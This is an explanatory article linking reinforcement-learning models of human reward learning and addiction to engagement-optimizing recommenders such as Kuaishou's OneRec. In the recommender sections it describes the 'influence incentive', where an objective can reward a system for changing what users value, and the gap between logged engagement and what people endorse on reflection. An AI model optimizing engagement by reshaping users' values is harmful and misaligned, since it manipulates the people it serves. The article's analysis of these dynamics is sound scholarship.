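# How an AI system that optimizes human responses can reshape what people value

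## Two learners, each part of the other's environment

Many of the systems that choose what people see online learn from their users. A recommender system, the software that picks the next video, post or advert, records how each person responds and adjusts its later picks to increase engagement, which operators measure in clicks, watch time and return visits. Some chatbots learn in a similar way from users' approval. All of these are optimizers, artificial systems that adjust their outputs to increase a measured human response.

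People learn too. Psychologists have studied for more than a century how humans and other animals come to repeat what has rewarded them, and since the 1980s that work has shared much of its mathematics with computer science. In those terms, a person is a human learner, who updates their values and habits from the rewards they experience. When a person uses an optimizer, each learner's output becomes the other's input, so the two form a closed loop. How each side learns determines whether the loop can change what people value, and by how much.

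### One video, one turn of the loop

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, is a convenient case because its engineers have published how their feed works. *OneRec Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) describes a recommender that generates the next video much as a language model generates the next word. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), published within months, describes a successor built for feeds with 400 million daily users.

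Suppose one of those users opens the app, and the system uses her viewing history to pick a one-minute clip of someone restoring a rusted axe. She watches fifty-five seconds and enjoys it more than she expected, so her brain comes to place slightly more value on being in the feed and, over later visits, on opening it. Meanwhile, the app logs her watch time, and a scoring rule marks the pick as a success because she watched longer than she usually watches clips of similar length. Training then makes the system more likely to show that clip, and clips with similar codes, to her and to viewers with similar histories. Both she and the system have changed slightly by the time it picks her next clip.

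### How the viewer learns

The standard account of her half of the loop starts from surprise. Liebenow, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders*, set out its two equations. The first defines the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

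The person is in situation s, moves to situation s′, and collects reward r. V(s) is the learned value of a situation, roughly the reward it has come to promise. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The second equation uses the error to correct the stored value:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α is a fraction that sets the size of the correction. Because the error includes V(s′), a situation that gives no reward itself can still gain value by leading to a good one. The method is called temporal difference learning because it compares successive moments.

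A third equation, the softmax rule, turns values into choices. If Q(a) is the stored value of action a, the probability of choosing it is

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. At β = 0 the person chooses at random; at a high β she nearly always takes the action with the highest value.

An example with invented numbers shows how the equations work. The viewer can be in two situations, looking at the app's icon or watching the feed. On each visit, the viewer receives a reward of 1 in the feed and 0 at the icon. The values of both situations start at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

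| Visit | Error on moving from icon to feed | V(icon) afterwards | Error in the feed | V(feed) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.225 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.875 |

The clips are equally good every time, yet the error they produce halves with each visit. The icon, which has never paid anything, climbs towards 0.9. If the feed then has a dull day and pays nothing, the error is −0.875 and V(feed) drops by half. Now treat the icon's value as the value of tapping it, let the alternative be a book with a stored value of 0.4, and set β at 3. The chance that she picks the app rises from 23 per cent before the first visit to 54 per cent after the third, and settles at 82 per cent. Learning of this kind corrects itself: a feed that never improves soon stops teaching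 her anything. (Some models of addiction remove exactly this property.)

Evidence that people on real platforms learn this way comes mostly from posting. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, treated likes as the reward and the gap between posts as the behaviour. Theory predicts shorter gaps when likes come at a higher rate, because waiting then means missing more likes. They analysed over a million posts by 4,168 people. On Instagram, their learning model fit the data better than a model with a fixed posting rate for about 70 per cent of users. An online experiment with 176 people, in which the researchers varied the rate of likes, confirmed that likes affected when people posted. A viewer's reward, however, is whatever she gets from the clip, which no log records, so extending the result from posting to watching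 is an inference, though a reasonable one.

### Dopamine as the error signal

Dopamine neurons may carry the prediction error in the brain. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that most of the midbrain dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques fired in response to an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. The neurons did not react to a fully expected reward, and they fell quiet when an expected reward failed to come. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, count this among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. Later experiments tested whether these signals cause learning. A rat that already knows a light predicts food will normally learn nothing about a tone added to the light, because the food is no surprise. Nasser, Calu and colleagues (2017), in *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, review an experiment in which rats did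 learn about the redundant cue when researchers stimulated dopamine neurons at the moment of the reward. Briefly silencing the neurons somewhat weakened the learned response to cues, even though the expected food had arrived.

The human evidence is thinner. In 2022, Liebenow and colleagues judged that dopamine signals in people track reward prediction errors, but that nobody had shown that these signals follow the temporal difference formula in particular. Some of the formula's predictions also fail in animal experiments, which led Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) to build a rival model in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field to either improve the framework substantially or abandon it. These doubts matter less for the question of what a feed does to its viewers, because the equations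 can describe how people choose even if dopamine doesn't carry δ.

### Planning, stored values and habit

A stored value is a running score with no record of why it is high, so it can go out of date. Suppose the viewer hears that her favourite cooking channel has left the app. If she plans, she stops opening the app for recipes at once. If she relies on the stored score, she keeps opening it until enough disappointing visits have lowered the score. Relying on stored values built by trial and error is called model-free control, and planning by working through the expected consequences is called model-based control.

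People use model-free and model-based control at the same time. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) had 17 people make about 200 pairs of choices for money. The first choice, between two symbols, led to one of two further screens. Each symbol led to its own usual screen 70 per cent of the time. The chance of winning on the second choice drifted slowly. The two kinds of control predict different choices after a symbol leads to its unusual screen and the person wins. Under model-free control, the person repeats the symbol because a win followed it, while under model-based control they switch to the other symbol because it usually leads to the screen that has just paid. The participants' choices fitted a blend, with median weights of 61 per cent on model-free values and 39 per cent on model-based ones. Brain scans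 showed the same blend in the ventral striatum, an area that receives dopamine and that most researchers had taken to be purely model-free. The sample was small and the participants varied a good deal, so the exact split matters less than the finding that people use both. Knowing that the feed has got worse therefore lowers its model-based value but leaves its model-free value unchanged.

The definition of habit is disputed. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* lays out one account, which treats habit as model-free control. This account fits the classic finding that animals trained on a task for a long time keep responding after the reward has lost its worth. On a stricter account, habit involves no values, only a tendency to repeat what one has often done before. The stricter sense is more useful for thinking about feeds because a model-free learner gradually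 leaves a feed that has gone bad, whereas a habit in the stricter sense can persist even when the feed is no longer rewarding.

Experiments in mice give the stricter sense some biological support. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes mice trained to go left or right depending on a sound. A dopamine signal at the back of the striatum accompanied their movements and shrank as the choice became predictable. The signal did not change significantly when rewards were larger or smaller than expected. Artificially stimulating it made the mice more likely to repeat the same response to the same sound.

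The evidence in people again comes from posting. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) fitted seven models to the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined reward learning with a habit that doesn't depend on reward. Users posted again sooner after a post that drew more likes than their recent ones, which habit alone cannot explain. Frequent posters relied more on habit, but this association is weak (a standardised slope of about 0.1) and comes from comparing different people, so it cannot show whether posting often builds the habit. The study found no link between reliance on habit and wellbeing.

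### The optimizer in the same terms

Engineers describe the other half of the loop in the same terms but reverse the roles. *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025) treats the recommender as the agent and the users as its environment. A neuroscientist watching the woman on the bus would also be correct to call her the agent and the feed her environment.

The optimizer's state is the person's history. For OneRec, the state includes an account identifier, age and gender, the last 20 interactions, 256 earlier ones with high engagement, and a compressed record of up to 100,000 videos, with playing times and likes. OneRec's action is the next video. For a chatbot, the state would be the conversation so far and the action would be the reply.

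Its reward is the measured response, and someone has to decide how to measure it. OneRec-V2 uses playing time. Raw seconds would favour long videos, so the rule sorts a viewer's past videos into groups of similar length and asks where the new playing time falls within its group:

q = (number of past videos in the group that she played no longer than this one) / (number of past videos in the group)

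If she has seen 40 clips of about a minute and played 36 of them for fifty-five seconds or less, q is 0.9. Videos whose q falls in the top quarter of the training batch score +1. Videos the viewer dislikes by pressing the "dislike" button score −1. Everything else scores 0 and is left out of the training. The rule resembles δ in that both compare an outcome with that person's own past. Fifty-five seconds may therefore score +1 this month and 0 next year, once her history has filled up with longer views.

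This score covers one video at a time and has no counterpart to γV(s′), the term that would account for how today's clip affects tomorrow's viewing. The textbook formulation includes that term because its recommender maximizes total reward over a whole sequence, including the way the user's state changes in response. Such an objective can reward changing the person, which researchers call an influence incentive. Even at Kuaishou, engineers introduce a longer horizon when they evaluate the system. They tested OneRec-V2 on 5 per cent of traffic for a week and judged it mainly by seven-day retention and total time in the app, which rose by 0.47 per cent on the main app and 0.74 per cent on its lighter version.

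The choice of reward shapes what the system learns. The team trained one version on playing time and another on a learned mixture of clicks, likes, comments and watch time. The first did better on time in the app, while the second raised comments on the main app by 15 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the first. The results also depended on which recommender had picked the videos in the training data. When the system learned only from reactions to the older recommender's picks, it lengthened watch time but reduced the number of videos viewed. When the data also included reactions to its own picks, making the loop closed, nearly every measure improved.

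### Three things called "values"

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* asserts that such signals "directly reflect real user preferences". The claim treats at least three things that people call values as one. The first is the stored value of an action, the Q in the softmax rule. The second is the pull of a cue, such as a notification badge, which psychologists call incentive salience. This pull can differ both from what the person has learned to expect and from what she enjoys. The third is an endorsed preference, what she would choose for herself on reflection. She may have a high stored value for the feed, feel a strong pull from the badge, and still wish she read more books.

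The optimizer observes none of the three. It sees only behaviour, which results from all of them mixed with habit. Under the softmax rule, how often someone chooses one of two options reveals only one number, β(Q₁ − Q₂). For the viewer who taps the icon 54 per cent of the time, that number is 0.15, which could come from a slight preference followed consistently, a larger one followed less consistently, or a mild habit with no preference at all. Daw and colleagues could separate two kinds of control only because they had built a task in which the two led to different choices.

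More signals help, up to a point. The trade publication PPC Land examined source code released by the social network X and counted fifteen kinds of response that X's ranking model predicts for each post, from favourites and dwell time to blocks, reports and "not interested". Using only timestamps and likes, Turner and colleagues showed that a suitable model can separate reward learning from habit in ordinary logs, so a platform could probably estimate stored values if it wanted to. Endorsed preferences are harder to estimate. A press of "dislike" or "not interested" comes nearest, but it judges only a single item. If someone regrets the whole evening but presses neither button, their log will still look like a series of successes. OneRec's engineers partly acknowledge the difficulty in their first report, where they write that the objectives behind a "good" recommendation are not well defined.

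### Where the two learners differ

The viewer and the system are less evenly matched than their shared equations make them look. She learns from what she watches, while OneRec's training pipeline takes in about 18 billion samples a day. What the system learns from one person's responses also changes what others see. When a kind of video is new to her, the system has usually already shown it to thousands of people with similar histories.

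Older recommenders trained in batches, separately from the system that served users. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, rebuilt its software so that the model could learn from feedback as it arrived, and OneRec also trains on live data. But one viewer's activity in an evening barely changes a model with a billion parameters. The system adapts faster through its state, which includes her last 20 interactions and helps determine the next pick. The feed can therefore respond to her mood within minutes even if no parameter changes. Her own values can shift just as quickly, after a single pleasant surprise.

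The system can draw on years of videos and their playing times, while her model-free learning keeps little more than a score. She also remembers some clips and can reason about them, but that is part of her slower, model-based learning.

Finally, OneRec was built to an objective and the viewer was not. Kuaishou's engineers wrote its scoring rule, can measure every day how well the system meets it, and can replace the rule if they dislike the results. Turner and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that human reward learning evolved when social approval took more effort to give and to earn than a like does, and so may misfire online, but their own data do not test it. The viewer also has preferences she endorses, which OneRec has no equivalent of, and she can act on them by deleting the app. But while the engineers can compare millions of viewers with and without a change to the feed, she can't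 observe what she would be like if she had never installed it.

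## Addiction as learning from an error that never reaches zero

The viewer of the feed learned less with each visit because her expectations were catching up with her rewards. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist A. David Redish modeled a learner whose expectations could never catch up. His main example was cocaine, which raises dopamine by direct chemical action. If dopamine carries the prediction error, each dose adds to that error no matter how well the user has learned to expect the drug.

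The model became one of the most widely used mathematical accounts of addiction. Several of its predictions have since failed, and because Redish stated every assumption as an equation, researchers can identify which one caused the failures.

### A floor under the error

Redish started from the temporal difference rule but discounted the reward as well as the value of the next situation, by a factor γ^d. Here d is the time the learner spends in situation s before moving on, so a longer wait reduces the worth of whatever comes next. He then split a drug's effect into two parts. R is an ordinary reward, which the learner can come to expect. D is a surge of dopamine that the drug causes chemically when it arrives. For a drug, the error becomes

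δ = max( γ^d [R + V(s′)] − V(s) + D, D )

Because the max operator takes the larger of the two quantities, the error on taking the drug never falls below D, whatever the learner expects. Every dose therefore raises the stored value by at least αD.

A one-state example shows the effect of the floor. Suppose a learner can press a lever that immediately delivers a reward of 1, with nothing of value afterwards, and the learning rate α is 0.1. For a natural reward, the error is 1 − V, which shrinks to zero as V approaches 1. For a drug with the same reward and D = 0.5, the error is the larger of 1.5 − V and 0.5. At first 1.5 − V is larger, and the drug acts like a natural reward of 1.5. The value passes 1 on the eleventh dose. After that the error stays at 0.5, so the value rises by 0.05 with every dose, without limit.

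| Exposures | Value of natural reward | Value of drug, with the floor | Value of drug, without the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 2.98 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 5.48 | 1.50 |

The last column shows the model without the max operator but otherwise unchanged. The error is then 1.5 − V, which reaches zero when the value V reaches 1.5. The learner still overvalues the drug by half, but the overvaluation stops growing. A runaway value therefore requires both extra dopamine and the assumption that learning can never cancel it. *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* (Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues, 2009) also notes that without the operator, the drug's value settles after a few learning steps, so a long-term user would behave much like a recent one.

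Redish included the floor because cocaine releases dopamine whether or not the brain expected the drug. That is well supported, but it doesn't show that the brain keeps learning from every surge as though the drug had been better than expected. Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values rise without limit, since the body compensates for repeated doses. He tried a version of the model in which dopamine loses 1 per cent of its effect with each dose. In the one-state example, the steps of 0.05 would then shrink and could never add up to more than 5. His simulations with this change behaved much as before, so the model needs values that keep climbing for a long time, but not without limit.

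### What the model explains

If the same learner can choose between the drug and a natural reward worth 3, the softmax rule with β = 1 gives an 18 per cent chance of choosing the drug after 20 doses and a 92 per cent chance after 100. Redish simulated a much weaker surge, with D at 0.025 and R at 1, and also found that how often the learner chose the drug depended on its past use and the size of the alternative reward. The drug's effect on the brain was the same at the thousandth dose as at the first, so casual use can, at least in principle, become compulsive without the user becoming more sensitive to the drug or more tolerant of it.

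The growing value also makes the learner less sensitive to cost. A cost of 0.5 cancels half of the drug's value when that value is 1, but only 9 per cent when it is 5.48. In Redish's simulations, rising costs reduced choices of natural rewards about twice as steeply as choices of the drug. He connected this to evidence that higher prices reduce drug use less than they reduce the use of other rewards, and to treatment programmes that give people vouchers for staying off cocaine. On his account, vouchers should work best early, before the drug's value exceeds that of anything a clinic could offer.

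In economists' older theory of rational addiction, users maximize their own benefit over time and stay addicted because quitting hurts now and brings benefits later. Redish's learner, by contrast, eventually makes the mistake of turning down larger rewards for a smaller one, because its stored value no longer reflects the rewards it receives. D represents a chemical effect on dopamine, so whether software can have a comparable effect is a separate question.

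### Blocking, punishment and saccharin

When a rat has already learned that a tone predicts food, it learns nothing about a light added to the tone. Psychologists call this blocking. In Redish's model, cocaine always produces an error, so a rat should learn about the added light however well it already expects the drug. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this prediction in 2007, in an experiment that Dezfouli and colleagues describe. One group of rats first took cocaine with a tone, while another took it with no signal. Both groups then took cocaine with the tone and a light together. In later tests, the light was rewarding only for the group that had not already learned about the tone, so blocking did occur with cocaine, contrary to the model's prediction.

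The floor on the error also implies that even a disappointing dose should raise the drug's value. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) examined this prediction in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*. But animals press a lever less when a drug reward is smaller than they expected, according to Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025) in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*.

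The evidence on punishment is more mixed. Suppose that in the one-state example a punishment worth −10 follows the first dose. The first quantity in the equation becomes 1 − 10 − 0 + 0.5 = −8.5. The floor of 0.5 is larger, so the drug's value still goes up by 0.05. Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, regard this as directly contradicting the animal evidence. Vanderschuren and Everitt (2004), for instance, found that a signal associated with shock stopped rats from seeking cocaine after limited use but not after prolonged use. The same signal stopped rats from seeking sugar however long they had been taking it.

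The contradiction is narrower than Keramati and Gutkin suggest. In that experiment, the threat applied to the search for cocaine, which comes before the drug. Redish's model can accommodate this, because harm that comes before the drug counts in full until the drug's value exceeds it. The model leaves out only harm that comes after the drug. Still, it is hard to believe that a rat would learn nothing from a severe shock that always followed its first few doses.

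If a drug's value keeps rising, it should eventually beat any fixed alternative. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Lenoir, Serre and colleagues gave 43 rats eight choices a day between two levers. One delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with calorie-free saccharin. Each day the rats tried both levers before choosing, so they knew what each one did. They preferred saccharin from the second day. Across the experiments, 94 per cent of rats preferred it, even when the researchers raised the cocaine dose sixfold, delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds or made both rewards require more presses.

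These rats took only about three doses of cocaine a day, but Lenoir and colleagues also tested 11 rats that had taken far more, and these soon came to prefer saccharin as well. They had been taking cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks, and their daily intake had risen from 7 to 26 milligrams, about a hundred times the dose on offer in each choice. Most of a further 24 rats, which had already learned to prefer the cocaine lever when the other lever gave nothing, also came to prefer saccharin. These results make it harder to defend the model by arguing that the first rats took too few doses for cocaine's value to overtake saccharin's.

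The result does not hold for every animal or every alternative. In *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards* (Pascoli, Python and colleagues, 2026), 49 mice chose between a high dose of cocaine and a drop of a fatty solution, and 55 per cent preferred cocaine. At a lower dose, tested in 25 mice, none of the groups that the researchers identified preferred cocaine. Redish's model can explain why the dose and the alternative matter, but it is much harder to reconcile with rats that take cocaine heavily for weeks and then give most of it up for sweet water.

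### Repairs to the model

Dezfouli and colleagues kept the floor but added a baseline, ρ, against which the brain measures every reward:

δ = max( r + V(s′) − V(s) + D, D ) − ρ

Part of the baseline is a running average of recent rewards, as in a healthy learner. The other part starts at zero, and each dose raises it slightly, while each natural reward lets it fall back. In the one-state example, the drug's value rose by 0.05 per dose. Once the baseline ρ reaches 0.2, each dose adds only 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.03, and at 0.5 the value stops rising. The error can now reach zero, so blocking occurs. Because the baseline rises slowly, the value still takes many doses to peak, and the simulated learner ignores punishment only after long use.

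The baseline also accounts for a drug's effect on the rest of a person's life, which Redish's 2004 model leaves out. In that model, a heavy user values everything other than the drug normally. A raised baseline makes ordinary rewards disappointing and discourages waiting, because each moment without a reward counts as a loss. In the simulations, learners with a longer history of drug use more often chose a small reward now over a large one later. Ahmed and Koob had found some biological support for the idea in rats. The level of stimulation needed to activate the reward system rose in rats with long daily access to cocaine but not in those with short access.

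The repaired model keeps the floor, so it still predicts that a punishment following the drug has no effect, however severe. Dezfouli and colleagues derived this prediction themselves, called it questionable and suggested replacing the max operator with something softer. Their model also loses the drug's learned value once the drug is gone, which makes relapse hard to explain, and it doesn't account for why only some rats become resistant to punishment.

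Keramati and Gutkin traced the problem to how parts of the brain pass values to each other. They describe a decision as a hierarchy, with an abstract plan, such as making tea, at the top and the movements that carry it out at the bottom. Each level learns partly from the value held by the level above, which speeds up learning because the top level has fewer steps to learn about. Dopamine circuits running from the lower (ventral) to the upper (dorsal) part of the striatum carry these values down the hierarchy, and a drug adds D at each transfer.

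Suppose the top level's value for the drug reflects all its consequences and is −1. With D = 0.5 and five levels, the values down the hierarchy settle at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A person could sincerely judge the drug not worth taking while their habits strongly favour taking it. For food, D is zero and all five levels settle at the same value. Because the values settle in both cases, blocking occurs after enough training. Early in learning the top level controls behaviour, so punishment works. With practice the lower levels become more reliable and take over, and by then they overvalue the drug.

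The model fits dopamine measurements that Willuhn and colleagues (2012) took in rats over three weeks of cocaine use. Cues for cocaine triggered dopamine release in the ventral striatum almost from the start, but in the dorsal striatum only after extensive use, and not at all there if the researchers had damaged the ventral striatum on the same side. Keramati and Gutkin built their model knowing about this finding, so it is weaker support than a successful prediction would be. Their new prediction is that if punishment starts to follow cocaine after long use, the cue should soon push dopamine below its normal level in the ventral striatum while still raising it in the dorsal striatum.

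By 2008, Redish no longer treated addiction as a single fault. In *A unified framework for addiction* (2008), Redish, Jensen and Johnson listed ten ways in which a decision-making system can go wrong. Runaway value in the habit system is only one of them. Others include overvaluing the drug when planning, discounting the future too steeply, losing the balance between planning and habit, and misreading the situation. For example, a gambler who blames every loss on an unlucky day may never count those losses against gambling itself. Two people with the same addiction may have developed it for different reasons and may need different treatment. However, a framework with ten possible causes is much harder to refute than the single equation of 2004.

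### Recording from the neurons

Redish's model also predicts that dopamine neurons will respond more and more strongly to cues for a drug, until they respond far more to those cues than to cues for anything else. Lehmann and colleagues regard this as the leading explanation of why drug cues trigger relapse, but pointed out that nobody had tested it directly. They tested it in two experiments at separate institutions, with 11 rats in each.

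In the first experiment, seven of the rats learned that one tone came with an infusion of remifentanil, a very short-acting opioid, that a second tone came before sugar water and that a third meant nothing. The other four rats never received the opioid. The researchers recorded from individual neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain rich in dopamine neurons. Across 21 neurons, responses to the drug tone and the sugar tone did not differ significantly. The rats could tell the tones apart, and in a separate test they worked harder for the opioid than for the sugar.

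The second experiment was designed to make the drug option better than water alone. After pressing a lever, the rats heard a sound that signaled which of two ports to visit. One port gave water. The other gave the same amount of water plus the opioid remifentanil for five rats, or harmless saline for six. Four of the five opioid rats reacted more eagerly to the drug sound than to the water sound. Their dopamine neurons responded only slightly more to the drug sound. The saline rats' neurons showed a similar difference between the two sounds, so the opioid probably didn't cause it. A light that came on just before the reward produced no significant difference.

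The overall level of activity did change. In both experiments, the dopamine neurons of rats with a history of opioids fired faster at rest and responded more strongly to sugar or water and to the cues for them. The fifth opioid rat, which showed no special eagerness for the drug, had dopamine responses more like those of rats that had never taken opioids. Lehmann and colleagues propose that opioids amplify responses to all rewards in the setting where the animal takes the drug, and that other brain systems then direct the extra motivation towards the drug. The researchers didn't manipulate the neurons, so this remains a hypothesis.

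The study was small, and nearly all the rats were male. Each sound always had the same meaning, so differences between the sounds could have affected the results. The researchers also recorded neuron firing rather than dopamine release, and the two can differ. With 21 neurons, they could have missed a modestly stronger response to the drug cue. But the runaway hypothesis predicts a response that climbs towards its maximum, and a difference that large would have been hard to overlook.

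Pascoli and colleagues tested the runaway more directly by measuring dopamine release in mice. As an artificial reward, they used light to switch on dopamine neurons that they had genetically modified to respond to it. Dopamine surged at each stimulation even after the mice had fully learned to expect it, as Redish's model predicts, whereas the surge at the delivery of the fatty solution disappeared with learning. Twenty-nine mice then went through more than 500 further trials over four weeks. According to the model, the surge at every stimulation should have added to the value of the cue, but the dopamine response to the cue did not grow, and the mice did not come to prefer the stimulation.

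In the mice, the drug's value settled while the surge continued. Neither version of the one-state example matches this. With the floor, continuing surges should keep raising the value. Without the floor, the value settles, but the error at delivery should also fall to zero. The baseline that Dezfouli and colleagues added could in principle produce both results, since it subtracts a slow background level and leaves the surge in place. Lehmann and colleagues mention another possibility, a theory in which dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In that theory, a cue's importance can level off even though the drug keeps releasing dopamine.

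The mouse results do not entirely agree with the opioid recordings. When Pascoli and colleagues lengthened the stimulation from 2 bursts to 30, the cue's dopamine response grew and many mice switched their preference. Cues for high-dose cocaine triggered about 2.4 times as much dopamine as cues for the fatty solution. So drug cues can have a stronger effect than natural ones, but in these mice the difference came from the strength of the reward, not how often they had received it. Task design may explain part of the disagreement. Each mouse trial opened with a signal specific to one reward, whereas the largest dopamine response in the second rat experiment came when the lever appeared, before the rat knew which reward was on offer.

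Evidence from people is sparse. Neuroscience News' *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System* summarizes a study in *Neuron* that found that people with cocaine addiction had weaker prediction error signals in the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in judging value. That fits a raised baseline better than a general amplification. But the study compared people who were already addicted with people who were not, so the difference might have existed before the addicted group first took cocaine.

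### What stored values leave out

Redish's equations begin with a learner who is already taking the drug. Manu (2025), in *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, argues that such models therefore miss much of addiction. People often start using a drug on purpose, to relieve distress or to belong to a group, and they may plan carefully to get more of it. Many recover without treatment, often when their circumstances improve or they find something else that matters to them. Rats also respond to their circumstances. Even those with long experience of heroin or methamphetamine consistently choose the company of another rat over the drug. Manu also questions whether dopamine should be central to these models, since mice that cannot produce it still develop a preference for cocaine.

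Some of these objections are unfair to the 2004 model. A rat may choose company over heroin because it values company highly, which the model allows for. Redish also stated that dopamine was unlikely to be the only reason drugs are addictive, and he listed withdrawal, tolerance and individual differences among the things he had left out. He asked readers to judge the theory by whether its predictions came true, so the findings on blocking and saccharin choices count against it more than its omissions do.

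Other examples are harder for this model to explain. Grimm and colleagues (2001) found that rats sought cocaine more intensely the longer they went without it. A stored value changes only when experience updates it, so it should not rise while the drug is absent. People who quit a drug they can still get, without being offered vouchers, are also hard to explain because they act against a high stored value. To describe them, a model needs at least the planning that Daw and colleagues found alongside stored values in their choice experiment, and some explanation of why a person would start planning for a different life.

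## Incentive salience, or wanting that separates from liking

Redish's model and its repairs explain a drug's pull by the value the brain has stored for it. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that stored value is only part of the explanation. In their account, a cue for a reward triggers a burst of motivation whose strength depends on both past learning and the state of the brain at that moment. They call this motivation incentive salience, or "wanting", in quotation marks to distinguish it from a considered decision to pursue a goal. "Liking" is the pleasure of the reward, and learning connects the cue to the reward. "Wanting", "liking" and learning usually rise and fall together, so researchers have had to find ways to change one without the others.

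### Taking the three apart

A rat's facial reactions give some indication of how much it likes a taste. Sweet tastes make rats, apes and human infants lick their lips or put out their tongues, and bitter tastes make them gape. In the 1980s most researchers believed that dopamine produced pleasure, so Berridge expected drugs that block dopamine to weaken the reactions to sweetness. The drugs made no difference, according to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024). Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the striatum never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own. Yet they licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, and they could still learn to dislike the taste.

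Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded that dopamine is needed neither for pleasure nor for learning about rewards, only for wanting them. The conclusion about pleasure has held up better than the one about learning. Rats can learn a new dislike without dopamine, so some learning doesn't require it, but the experiments on redundant cues showed that dopamine can also drive learning.

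Raising dopamine has the opposite effect to removing it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes experiments in which rats learned that a lever earned sugar and, separately, that a cue predicted sugar. Amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, made the rats press much more while the cue was present. When the cue ended after about 30 seconds, their pressing returned to its usual rate. In other experiments, stimulating dopamine in this way did not make rats like sweet tastes more.

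An animal can want even something that hurts it. Researchers stimulated the amygdala, a region that can activate the dopamine system, whenever rats encountered a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but the stimulated rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. The stimulation doesn't make things more pleasant, so this case, though artificial, shows that a brain can produce strong wanting without pleasure.

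Rats also differ in whether a learned cue attracts them. If a lever appears shortly before food drops into a dish, some rats approach and nibble the lever ("sign-trackers") while others go to the dish ("goal-trackers"). Both have learned that the lever predicts food. According to the review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026), the dopamine response moves from the food to the lever only in sign-trackers, and blocking dopamine stops rats from becoming sign-trackers but not goal-trackers. If dopamine signaled only prediction error, the response should move to the lever in both groups. But *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* (2014) simulates both kinds of rat with two learning systems and explains the nibbling by values learned in training, so this difference alone doesn't refute learning accounts.

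Wanting and liking also separate in people. Patients with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine, and many become apathetic, but they rate milkshakes just as pleasant as other people do. Up to 45 per cent of patients on medicines that directly stimulate dopamine receptors experience strong new urges, which can develop into compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. Some patients crave far more of another medicine, L-dopa, than their doctors prescribe, without liking it more than other patients do.

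### A gain on the learned value

The idea that a cue's pull depends on the body's current state is older than the dopamine research. As *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts, the psychologist Frederick Toates proposed in the 1980s that food cues, like food itself, have a stronger effect on a hungry animal. Zhang and colleagues turned the idea into an equation:

Ṽ(s) = κr + γV(s′)

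Here r is the reward that the animal has learned to associate directly with the cue, and V(s′) is the learned value of whatever comes next. The gain κ is a positive number that reflects hunger, a drug in the blood or a lasting change in the dopamine system. Ṽ(s) is the cue's pull at that moment. When κ is 1, the pull equals the cue's learned value. When κ changes, the pull changes immediately, but the learned values stay the same.

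Suppose a cue comes just before a snack worth 1, with nothing of value afterwards. The cue's learned value is 1, and when κ = 1 its pull is also 1. If the alternative is worth 1.5 and β is 3, the softmax rule gives an 18 per cent chance of choosing the snack. If hunger doubles κ, the pull becomes 2 and the chance rises to 82 per cent, although the person has learned nothing new. When the hunger passes, the chance returns to 18 per cent. To have the same effect, a stored value would have to rise to 2 through repeated rewards that were better than expected, and it would fall again only after rewards that were worse than expected.

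Multiplying a negative value by a positive gain κ leaves it negative, so multiplication cannot turn an unpleasant cue into an attractive one. To model cues that do change in this way, Zhang and colleagues replace κr with r + log κ, which shifts the value instead of scaling it.

| κ | Pleasant cue (r = 1), multiplied | Unpleasant cue (r = −1), multiplied | Unpleasant cue (r = −1), shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
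| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.69 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −0.31 |
| 4 | 4 | −4 | 0.39 |

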